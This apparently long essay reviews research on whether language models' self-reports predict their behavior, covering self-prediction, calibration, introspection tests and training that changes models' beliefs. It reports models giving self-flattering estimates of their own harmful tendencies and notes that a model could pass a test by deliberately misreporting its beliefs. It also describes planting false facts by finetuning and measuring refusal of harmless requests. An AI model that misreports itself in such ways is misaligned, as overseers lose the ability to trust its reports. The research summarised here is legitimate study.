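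All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence that the self-reports were wrong, because the rate depends on how the scenarios were written. If waiting had been slightly more attractive, the same models might have seemed cautious. Comparing the models with each other avoids this problem, because they all faced the same scenarios. In this comparison too, the self-reports often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive, empathetic or assertive.

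The scores combined advice from many scenarios, which should have made them easier to predict from a general self-report, as combining did in the study of religion. But the models may have been too similar to rank reliably. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, ten models from different families agreed with one another more than 83% of the time.

Self-reports might also fail to predict behavior because questionnaires written for people ask about the wrong traits. Contreras therefore wrote one about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. He gave it to 25 models he selected, collected 2,500 of their responses to ordinary user prompts, and had 151 people rate a sample. The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was only 0.09.

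Unreliable human ratings don't explain this result. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness (roughly, how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses), yet their correlation with self-ratings was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance. Self-rated verbosity also barely correlated with how many words the models wrote (0.12).

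The self-reports didn't agree well with each other either. Contreras asked about the same tendencies through direct statements and through short scenarios with four possible answers, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. If a model's stated belief about itself changes with the format of the question, it is hard to see how that belief could explain the model's behavior.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The judges never rated models from their own developer, so a preference for their own text is unlikely to explain the higher correlation. That correlation also held when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant, without a correction for testing several scales. Still, a researcher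 who had used only model judges would have concluded that self-reports predict this behavior fairly well.

### Predicting a character's behavior

Some researchers use language models to play human subjects in simulated experiments. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether a model can predict how the characters it plays will behave. They used the trust game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Three open models first stated how traits such as age, openness or education affect trust or the amount people send, and then played 50 characters.

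The researchers compared the order each model predicted, such as which age group would send the most money, with the order in the simulated games. When they asked about trust without mentioning the game, the median rank correlation across nine traits was 0.80 for Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama 3.1, and 0.49 for the larger Llama. Explaining the game first lowered the correlation to 0.40 for Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama, and left the larger Llama at 0.50. Asking for dollar amounts was closest to the task in the game, but the correlations ranged from 0.83 for Gemma 2 to zero for the smaller Llama.

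These correlations are rough, because many traits have only a few levels. With two groups, such as citizens and non-citizens, a rank correlation can only be +1 or −1, and a random guess would be right half the time. The models also misjudged how much a trait matters. All three correctly predicted the order of the openness groups, but when they gave dollar amounts, they overestimated by about 55 percentage points how much of the variation in their characters' transfers openness would explain.

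If a model's self-report doesn't predict a behavior that varies, a researcher can't use the report to explain that behavior. For example, if models that call themselves cautious give no more cautious advice than others, their self-reported caution doesn't explain the differences in their advice. The models might still have stable beliefs about risk that shape their advice but that their questionnaire answers don't express, as Dockery and Bedeian think was true of LaPiere's hotel staff. The failure also applies only to the behavior tested, since a report that doesn't predict sycophancy may still predict confidence.

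### From a stated probability to a choice

A questionnaire answer gives only a vague idea of what behavior to expect. For example, a rating of 6 for caution doesn't determine how many cards to turn over in a card game. Stated probabilities are more precise, because decision theory specifies what someone with a given probability and given aims should do.

Suppose a model reads a weather report and states that there is a 40% chance of frost tonight. In another conversation, it reads the same report and has to decide whether a farmer should spend $100 to protect a crop. Frost would destroy $400 worth of the crop if it were left unprotected. The expected loss is 0.40 × $400 = $160, which is more than $100, so the farmer should pay. If the model had stated 10%, the expected loss would be $40 and the farmer should take the risk. In general, it is worth paying a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L* if the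 probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*, which is $100 / $400 = 0.25 in this example.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds its tests this way. The researchers ask for the probability five times in a conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs, and average the answers. They then present decisions with the same threshold in different forms, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. At a threshold of 0.25, a $100 bet would have to offer a profit of $300. Shared wording is less likely to explain a match here than in the study of policy claims. A tendency to favor words like "protect" might lead a model to recommend protecting the crop, but it wouldn't lead the model to stop recommending it exactly when the price passes $160.

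A researcher can also infer a probability from a model's choices. If a model protects the crop at every price up to $120 and at none above it, it acts as if the chance of frost were 30%. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probabilities inferred this way with the ones that models state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a single switching point, like the $120 in this example, in at least 95% of cases. For these two models and GPT-5.5, the stated and inferred probabilities were closer together than for Llama 4 or for Qwen 3.6 with its reasoning turned off. The comparison leaves out cases without a single switching point, where no one probability could account for the choices.

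Smolin and Wilder also found that the strongest models came closest to following the instruction to act on their stated probabilities. Weaker models' choices still varied systematically, as if some estimate guided them, but that estimate wasn't simply the stated probability. Whether it should be called a belief is a separate question.

### Do models bet on what they say?

Older models did much worse when they had to bet on real events. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would earn at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers asked each model for its probability, then told it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that puts an event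 at 70% when the market puts it at 50% should bet that it will happen.

Each model bet on the side implied by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so the arithmetic of betting was probably not the main difficulty.

Seeing the market's probability might have shifted the models' estimates, since it appeared only in the betting prompt. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely might reasonably move to 60% on learning that the market's probability is 50%. That would justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the opposite side. So the market's probability could help explain why bet sizes were often far from ideal, but it doesn't easily explain why so many bets went in the wrong direction.

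Pal and colleagues also found that the models bet consistently. They gave the models two goals, one of which rewarded more cautious betting, and the direction of each model's bets under one goal correlated at around 0.85 to 0.90 with its direction under the other. Something stable that the stated probability didn't capture seems to have determined which side a model took. It might have been a different estimate of the event, or a habit such as betting on "yes" or siding with the favorite.

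The same study also tested whether models defend an answer more often when they are more confident in it. A score of 1 meant that a model always became more likely to keep its answer as its confidence rose, and −1 meant the reverse. GPT-4o mini had the highest average score of the seven models, 0.88, and GPT-4o averaged 0.84, although both had been poor at betting on their beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44, so a developer who had tested only one of these behaviors would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

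### When nobody knows what the model wants

A mismatch between a model's stated probability and its choice can also come from its aims. A model that puts the chance of heart disease at 30% may still diagnose it if it treats a missed case as far worse than a false alarm. Researchers can state the payoffs in the prompt, but other things may still matter to the model. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for tests that work for any aims the model pursues with some consistency.

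The first test is whether the stated probability contains everything the model knows that is relevant to its decision. Among patients for whom a model states a 30% probability of heart disease, it diagnoses the disease in some and not in others. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that the 30% left out. The stated probability would then be an incomplete explanation of the decisions.

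The other test is whether choices move in the right direction. As the stated probability of a disease rises, a model should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient has it, though the shift may be gradual and somewhat random.

The researchers applied both tests to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, which they ran with high and with minimal reasoning. The models assessed patients for heart disease or diabetes, and infants brought in with fever or crying. Each of these four tasks had 200 cases. The models stated the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another they diagnosed it, ruled it out or declined to decide.

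All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the decisions always contained some information that the stated probability lacked, though often not much. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. On the test of the direction of choices, nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with passing, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly failed.

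A model could also fail the first test because its reports are noisy. Suppose it steadily estimates 30% for one patient and 40% for another, but states 35% for both because of rounding or a random draw. Its decisions may still reflect the difference even though its reports don't. So part of the failure may come from imprecise reporting of a belief that does guide the decisions.

Passing both tests would not prove that a model believes the probabilities it reports. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes, its reports and choices look exactly like those of some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. They describe this as closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving it. A model could also pass by deliberately misreporting its beliefs and then choosing as if the reports were true.

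Even if a model's stated beliefs predict its choices, it could have learned the two separately. Medical texts could have taught the model to link a certain pattern of symptoms with the phrase "about 80%" and, separately, with a diagnosis of heart disease. Another model trained on similar texts would probably give a figure close to 80% for the same patient, so its reports might predict the first model's diagnoses almost as well as the first model's own reports do.

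## Does a model's report tell us more than an outside observer could guess?

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's explanations of their own behavior are often no more accurate than a stranger's guesses. In one experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Students who had memorized "ocean" and "moon" were more likely than others to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from about 10% to about 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", the students seldom mentioned the words they had memorized. They said that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

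This shows only that people can be wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which words would change which answers. The guesses closely matched what the participants believed had influenced them but were unrelated to the words' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same popular theories about why people do things. If the participants could observe the causes of their own answers, they should have done better than the outsiders.

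Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this test was unfair, because the effect of the words shows up only when one compares students who memorized them with students who didn't, and each student knew only their own case. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are thinking at the moment, for example when they talk through a puzzle while solving it. They thought errors arise mainly when people explain afterwards something they never paid attention to. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people know their current sensations and plans, and doubted only that people can observe the processes that lead to their judgments.

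### Why models need the same comparison

A model could describe its own behavior accurately without any special knowledge of itself. Its training text contains a lot about chatbots, so a model that predicts it will refuse to help with a burglary may just know that chatbots refuse such requests. If a model predicts 70% of its own choices correctly, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well another model would have predicted the same choices.

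Smith and Miller's objection is easier to answer for models than for people. Every new conversation with a model starts from the same weights, so a researcher can ask it the same question many times, with and without the memorized words. She can then measure how the words affected that particular model's answers, which nobody could do for a particular student.

In August 2026, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued that research on models had adopted Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion without their comparison to outside observers. The post counted 22 forum posts about introspection in language models and found none that tested how well an outside observer would have done. That count covers only one forum, and several research papers do include an outside observer, though their results conflict.

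### When a model predicts its own answers

The best-known evidence that models have an advantage over outsiders comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024 and tested models that are now old. The researchers recorded how a model responded to short prompts, such as a request to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they showed it the prompt again and asked about a property of the response it would give, such as its second letter. If the model had continued the list with "Togo", the correct answer was "o". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

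Models did poorly at first, so the researchers trained each one further on 30,000 questions about its own responses and tested it on types of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The outside observer was a second model, which they trained on the same number of questions about the first model's responses.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's responses, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage in self-prediction can't come from one model being more capable. More training examples probably wouldn't eliminate it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after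 10,000 questions. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would respond. On prompts where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

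Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While reading the prompt, Llama may begin to compute its response and then pick out the second letter of that response. GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, because the same computation would produce GPT-4o's own response.

This explanation also suggests why the advantage might not extend to articles. The models struggled to predict properties of long texts, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also failed to detect biases towards particular opinions in their own answers, and the training did not consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge. An article's stance may be easier to predict than a character's name because there are only a few possible stances, but that would make it easier for an outside observer too.

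Later attempts to find the advantage have had mixed results. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asked models questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a math problem correctly. After the researchers added a misleading sentence, GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. But when asked separately, both models said the addition would not change their answer.

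Training improved such predictions, but it didn't consistently give models an advantage over outsiders. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, though models did have an advantage in predicting themselves when the researchers paired Qwen with an open model from OpenAI. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, the rules by which they produce outputs, and that they develop this access without being trained to.

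### Self-descriptions that fit any model

People who want to know whether a chatbot is safe usually care less about the second letter of its next reply than about broader tendencies, such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and exploiting loopholes in a task. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' predictions about such tendencies. They used nine evaluations and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. The model then predicted these rates, and they correlated its predictions with its behavior.

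They varied how much information the model received and whom the question was about. The table gives the average correlations.

| Information provided | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves, averaged) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | — | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
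| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves, averaged) |

More information improved the predictions, but a model that saw the exact questions did just as well predicting what "capable AI agents in general" would do as predicting what it would do itself.

The 0.35 correlation for other models somewhat exaggerates the outsiders' advantage, because averaging several answers cancels some of their noise. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models. They therefore described other models almost as well as the model that gave them.

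Such a result would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive about itself to report. They nearly did behave alike on tests of ability, where they found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measured variation on those tests was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents break rules while carrying out a task, the figure was as high as 97%. Models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior on these rule-breaking tests somewhat better than their answers about agents in general did. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well on average.

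The researchers also used the kind of partial correlation described earlier to measure how much a self-report adds to knowing how other models behave. A report based only on a description added nothing detectable (0.04). A prediction based on the exact questions added a little (0.12), though some of that may come from understanding the questions better rather than from self-knowledge.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from near zero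 to as much as 60%.

The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training models on their own records, as Binder and colleagues had done, taught them to predict some of their behavior. It also changed that behavior, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might predict a single response but not a general tendency. When a model reads a prompt, it already computes something about its response to that prompt, but it doesn't compute in any one conversation how often it gives in across hundreds of them. A model's rating of rent control may fall between these cases, since it concerns one policy but has to match what the model writes about that policy in a long article.

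### How training shapes self-reports

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training shapes what models say about themselves in two ways. It gives them a warm character that claims joy, absorption and a sense of meaning. It also discourages some models from claiming distress, loss of control or an ambition for power. Some of the same researchers had earlier found one dominant component in models' questionnaire answers, which the theory splits into two.

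To test the theory, the researchers compared 67 models before and after this later training. Scores for the warm character rose in 62 of them, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Willingness to claim distress and similar states changed little on average, but rose or fell sharply in some models. One Qwen model's score dropped from 0.47 to 0.08.

A model could score low because it can't produce such statements convincingly. To check this, the researchers had 41 chatbots answer the same questions both as themselves and as a typical person. The quarter of models least willing to claim such states scored 0.19 on distress as themselves and 0.47 as a person. The most willing quarter scored 0.54 and 0.58. So the least willing models could produce the answers, but gave them much less often about themselves.

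Questionnaire scores also depended on how readily a model agreed with statements of any kind. The two scales correlated at 0.36, but this fell to 0.03 once the researchers controlled for how often a model agreed with both a statement and its opposite. The researchers also had to question the versions from before and after training in different formats, which weakens the comparison between them.

The scores were very stable, correlating at 0.93 when the researchers repeated the same items after eight months. A model can therefore give the same account of itself for months because its training taught it that account, even if it is inaccurate. Plisiecki and colleagues leave open whether the training changes only the reports or other behavior too.

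Their questions concern feelings and character, so the findings apply most directly to statements such as "I would never lie". They might apply less to ratings of rent control, since those aren't about the model. But if a company trains a model to sound neutral when asked for its opinion, its rating could move to the middle of the scale while its articles stay slanted.

### Can models say what drove a choice?

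Nisbett and Wilson asked people *why* they had acted, whereas most of these studies asked models *what* they would do. A model could predict that it will write "Togo" without being able to explain why. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, came closer to Nisbett and Wilson's question by asking models which consideration had mattered most in a choice.

In one version, a model chose between two drugs to improve patients' health over five years. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (roughly, how reliably patients take it), and neither was better on everything. The model picked a drug and named the most important attribute. Other versions used public policies and software.

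The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's choices on 400 problems. It gives each attribute a weight and multiplies that weight by the difference between the two drugs on that attribute. For example, efficacy might have a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 in favor of A and safety contributes 2 in favor of B. The formula therefore predicts B, with safety as the main driver. Like an outside observer's guess, this prediction is based only on the options and the language model's past choices.

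The formula predicted 80.4% of the language models' choices on 100 new problems. Much of this success required no knowledge of the particular model, since a rule that weighted all attributes equally was only 11% less accurate. The attribute the language model named was the one that mattered most in the formula 61.0% of the time. This is better than chance, but a random guess among the attributes that favored the chosen option would also often be right, because there were never more than three.

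The formula doesn't perfectly record what drove each choice. When two attributes contributed almost equally, the choice had no clear main driver. The model and the formula disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and still disagreed 11% of the time in the quarter with the clearest driver.

To test whether the formula or the model was right, the researchers took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the description. Removing the attribute the formula had picked changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes were probably noise, because models often changed their choice when the researchers only repeated or reordered a problem. But the formula was clearly better at finding the attribute with the larger effect, so an observer with a record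 of the model's choices could correct the model's account of its reasons.

The models' stated reasons weren't arbitrary. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. Freedman and Toni describe the pattern as a weak "superficial belief". The models choose as if they had priorities, but can only partly report them.

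### What would count as introspection?

A model's report might also seem to show knowledge of its internal states when it is based only on the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something inside the model that the prompt alone doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent its internal state *as* a state it is in, which they call second-order computation. A program that prints "my activity was altered" whenever some internal number gets too high could be right every time without meeting the second condition.

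A later study reexamined an experiment that seemed to show introspection. The experimenters had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new ones. The sentences described everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. Llama sorted the new sentences with accuracy well above chance.

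Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that used only the numerical codes for the words, before Llama had processed them. When the groups were based on the main patterns in Llama's activity, the classifier was at least as accurate as Llama. These groups followed features of the sentences themselves, so sorting them didn't require information from inside the model. In another version of the task, the groups still reflected Llama's activity but were unrelated to what the sentences meant. Llama's accuracy dropped to only slightly above what it would have achieved by always choosing the larger group.

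The classifier's success shows that the experiment couldn't distinguish introspection from other ways of reaching the same answer. It doesn't prove that Llama lacks introspection. Singh and colleagues raise a similar problem for tests of whether models can report which of two conflicting facts dominates internally, and question whether models that detect injected concepts are observing their own states. They regard the results in *Looking Inward* as compatible with privileged access, because a model that simulates itself uses information an outsider lacks. But the results don't meet the second-order condition, because simulating a response doesn't amount to representing one's own state.

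A model's reported beliefs can help explain its articles even if the model produces those reports without second-order computation, that is, without representing its own states. A fuel gauge is informative because its needle depends on the fuel in the tank, even though the gauge doesn't represent itself. Similarly, a model's rating of rent control is informative if it depends on the same state that shapes its articles.

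The model may not even need to introspect to give such a rating. Singh and colleagues mention the philosopher Alex Byrne's view that people answer the question "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky. A model asked about rent control could likewise give a rating by processing the claim about rents. If the same processing also shapes its articles, the rating expresses a belief that affects them, even though the model hasn't observed anything about itself.

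### Confidence that tracks consistency

Confidence ratings can show whether a model's report depends on its own state, because researchers can compare them with both the facts and the model's answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. However, the models stated their confidence before training, while the researchers read it directly from the models' internal activity afterward, so part of the gain could come from the change of method.

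They then compared this confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that a model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how strongly the model favors any one option. It ranges from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model always gives the same answer. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 97% and each of three other options 1%. Its consistency is about 0.88 by the paper's formula. If the correct answer is C, its accuracy is 0.01.

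Confidence followed accuracy on questions similar to those used in training, but followed consistency more closely on less familiar topics. For one Qwen model answering medical questions on new topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

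Yax and colleagues liken the accuracy signal to what an observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. The consistency signal is closer to a first-person report because it reflects how concentrated the model's own answers are. It also worked on unfamiliar topics, where the accuracy signal largely failed.

Confidence that follows consistency is a serious weakness for a user who wants the right answer, since a model can be consistently wrong. In one comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of its answers agreed. But such confidence may be just what a researcher who studies beliefs needs, because she wants to know how firmly the model leans towards a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The experiment shows that training can extract this information from small models, but it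 doesn't show that chatbots use it when someone asks how sure they are.

Evidence is mixed on how well chatbots' stated confidence tracks their accuracy without such training. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that two models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers to 100 trivia questions very well, and much better than agreement among three further answers did. However, the two models made only 17 errors between them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), three of six models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, and a rating was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right.

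### True reports without privileged access

Nisbett and Wilson also described a study in which participants read a job application and judged the applicant. When her academic record was excellent, they rated her as more intelligent and said that the record had influenced them. Their report was correct, even though observers who knew only the outline of the study guessed the same influence.

A model's report can be true even if an outside observer predicts the model's behavior or reasons just as well, but the researcher then has one less reason to trust the report over the observer's guess. Suppose a model says that it wrote in favor of rent control because tenants need protection, and five other models guess that this was its reason. All six may be right. The researcher can test their explanation by asking the first model for articles about a city where the tenants are rich and the landlords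 are poor. If the articles favor rent control just as strongly, the need to protect tenants probably wasn't the reason.

Privileged access doesn't guarantee that a report names a cause. Binder and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting their own responses, but didn't ask the models to explain those responses. A model that simulates its own answer could know that it would recommend a rent cap and still be wrong about why.

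A generic report is least useful when a model is unusual. Suppose a company's training accidentally makes one model hostile to landlords. If that model bases its self-report on a general picture of AI assistants, it will report that it treats landlords fairly, and other models will describe it the same way. That description would be accurate for most models, but it would not help an auditor who is trying to find the exceptions.

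## If a belief is changed, do the report and the behaviour change together?

Researchers can make an unusual model instead of waiting to find one. For instance, they can train a model to be hostile to landlords, then check whether its self-reports change along with its articles. This is a stronger test than correlating ratings with articles, because the researchers choose what to change. The popularity of rent control and the wording of the two prompts stay the same, so neither can explain a shift.

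### What each outcome would mean

Siphoning fuel out of a car lowers both the fuel gauge's reading and the distance the car can travel. Bending the gauge's needle changes only the reading. Blocking the fuel line stops the car but doesn't change the reading.

Suppose a researcher tries to weaken a model's belief that rent caps help tenants. If the model's rating of rent caps and its articles about them both become less favorable, she may have changed one belief that shapes both. If only the rating falls, she has changed something that affects the rating but not the articles, such as how the model uses the scale. If only the articles change, an auditor who relied on ratings would miss whatever she changed.

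If only the report or only the behaviour changes, the model may still have a belief that influences both. The researcher may have left that belief intact and changed a later step that affects only one of them. She needs separate evidence that the belief itself changed, such as different answers to factual questions about rents.

If the report and the behaviour change together, the result is also ambiguous, because training may have changed each of them separately. Training adjusts a very large number of weights at once, and an adjustment that makes one kind of output more likely can alter others. On Woodward's account of causation, a proper intervention on the belief would affect the model's articles only through that belief, and nobody can guarantee that training meets this condition.

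### Training new preferences into a model

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models further on examples of risky or cautious choices, then asked the models about themselves in conversations that gave no hint of the training. Models that had learned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. The examples never described the models that way, so the models couldn't have been repeating a description from them.

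In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out two possible explanations for this result. The models may have had some access to their new tendency, or the training that made them take risks may also have made them call themselves risk-seeking. The second is easy to believe, since people in novels and forum posts who make big gambles often describe themselves as daring.

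Plunkett and colleagues therefore trained models on preferences that no ordinary text would link to a self-description. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth" always chose between condos, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height. If condo A scores 0.5 higher than condo B on light, 0.8 higher on ceiling height and the same on the other three attributes, A's advantage is 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.8 = 8, so Macbeth picks A.

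Researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per decision-maker, without showing them how heavily each decision-maker weighed each attribute. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the models' actual weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The weights reported by the original models, which had not been trained on these choices, correlated with the trained models' actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

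The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, with the correlation for GPT-4o rising from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

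Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on choices may have created, as a side effect, a disposition to report the right weights. But the first round of training contained no reports, so whatever it changed in the model to produce the choices must also have affected the reports. The most ordinary explanation is that the model learned a fact about a character, such as "Macbeth likes light and dislikes high ceilings", which it can use both to choose a condo and to answer a question about Macbeth. The same state would then produce both outputs, but it would be information about Macbeth, and the model would need no insight into its own workings.

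### Training on reactions to a late bus

A more ambitious experiment drew on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. Beck's theory holds that a few core beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, shape what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They made six versions of each model, with reactions written as if by someone who felt a different way in each: incapable, capable, worthless, worthy, unlovable or lovable.

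The researchers tested the models with a questionnaire written by clinicians. It had 96 situations, each with six replies, one per belief. The model's choice was the reply to which it assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. The researchers looked mainly at questions unlike the training material, about rules for living, coping, memory and the causes of events. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time.

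Training on almost anything might shift a model's answers, so Wu and colleagues also trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events as a control. Neutral training alone raised the share of "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 percentage points. In the versions trained on "worthy" reactions, the share was 5 to 17 points higher than in the neutral versions. For every belief and every repetition of the training, the version trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral version did.

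Training also did more than make the models gloomier or more cheerful. When a model chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as its training, it chose the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% that tone alone would produce. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised the choice of "worthless" more than the choice of "unlovable". The clinicians had also confused these two beliefs more often than any other negative pair.

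Training also changed behavior on unrelated tasks. Models trained to sound incapable were 7 to 16 points more likely than models trained to sound capable to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. Without that option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. The researchers had predicted this effect, and it held in all five sets of models they tested. The figures compare two trained versions, so part of the gap may come from the "capable" version becoming less likely to express doubt.

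Standard self-report scales did worse. When Wu and colleagues had the models rate themselves on these scales, the scores became more positive or negative but didn't distinguish "incapable" from "worthless" or "unlovable". An auditor with only the ratings could have seen that a model now described itself negatively, but not whether it would withhold answers it knew or, like the "worthless" models, fail to mention its own needs. The report and the behavior changed together, but the report lacked the detail needed to explain the behavior.

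The models may have learned a way of portraying everyone, themselves included, rather than a belief specifically about themselves. When the researchers presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, one Llama model still shifted by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when they were presented as its own replies. Judgments about the model itself, about Sam and about a third person who never appeared in training changed by similar amounts. Putting the belief in the prompt also had most of the same effects on behavior, as one would expect if the training had given the model a character to play.

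### Planting a false fact

Beliefs about the world are closer to the rent control example, and researchers can change them by fabricating evidence. In synthetic document finetuning, they have a language model write many documents that treat a false claim as true, such as news reports and encyclopedia entries, and train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested whether a model trained this way used the false claim in related reasoning, held to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents things it had already learned. Planted facts often passed these tests, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were brittle.

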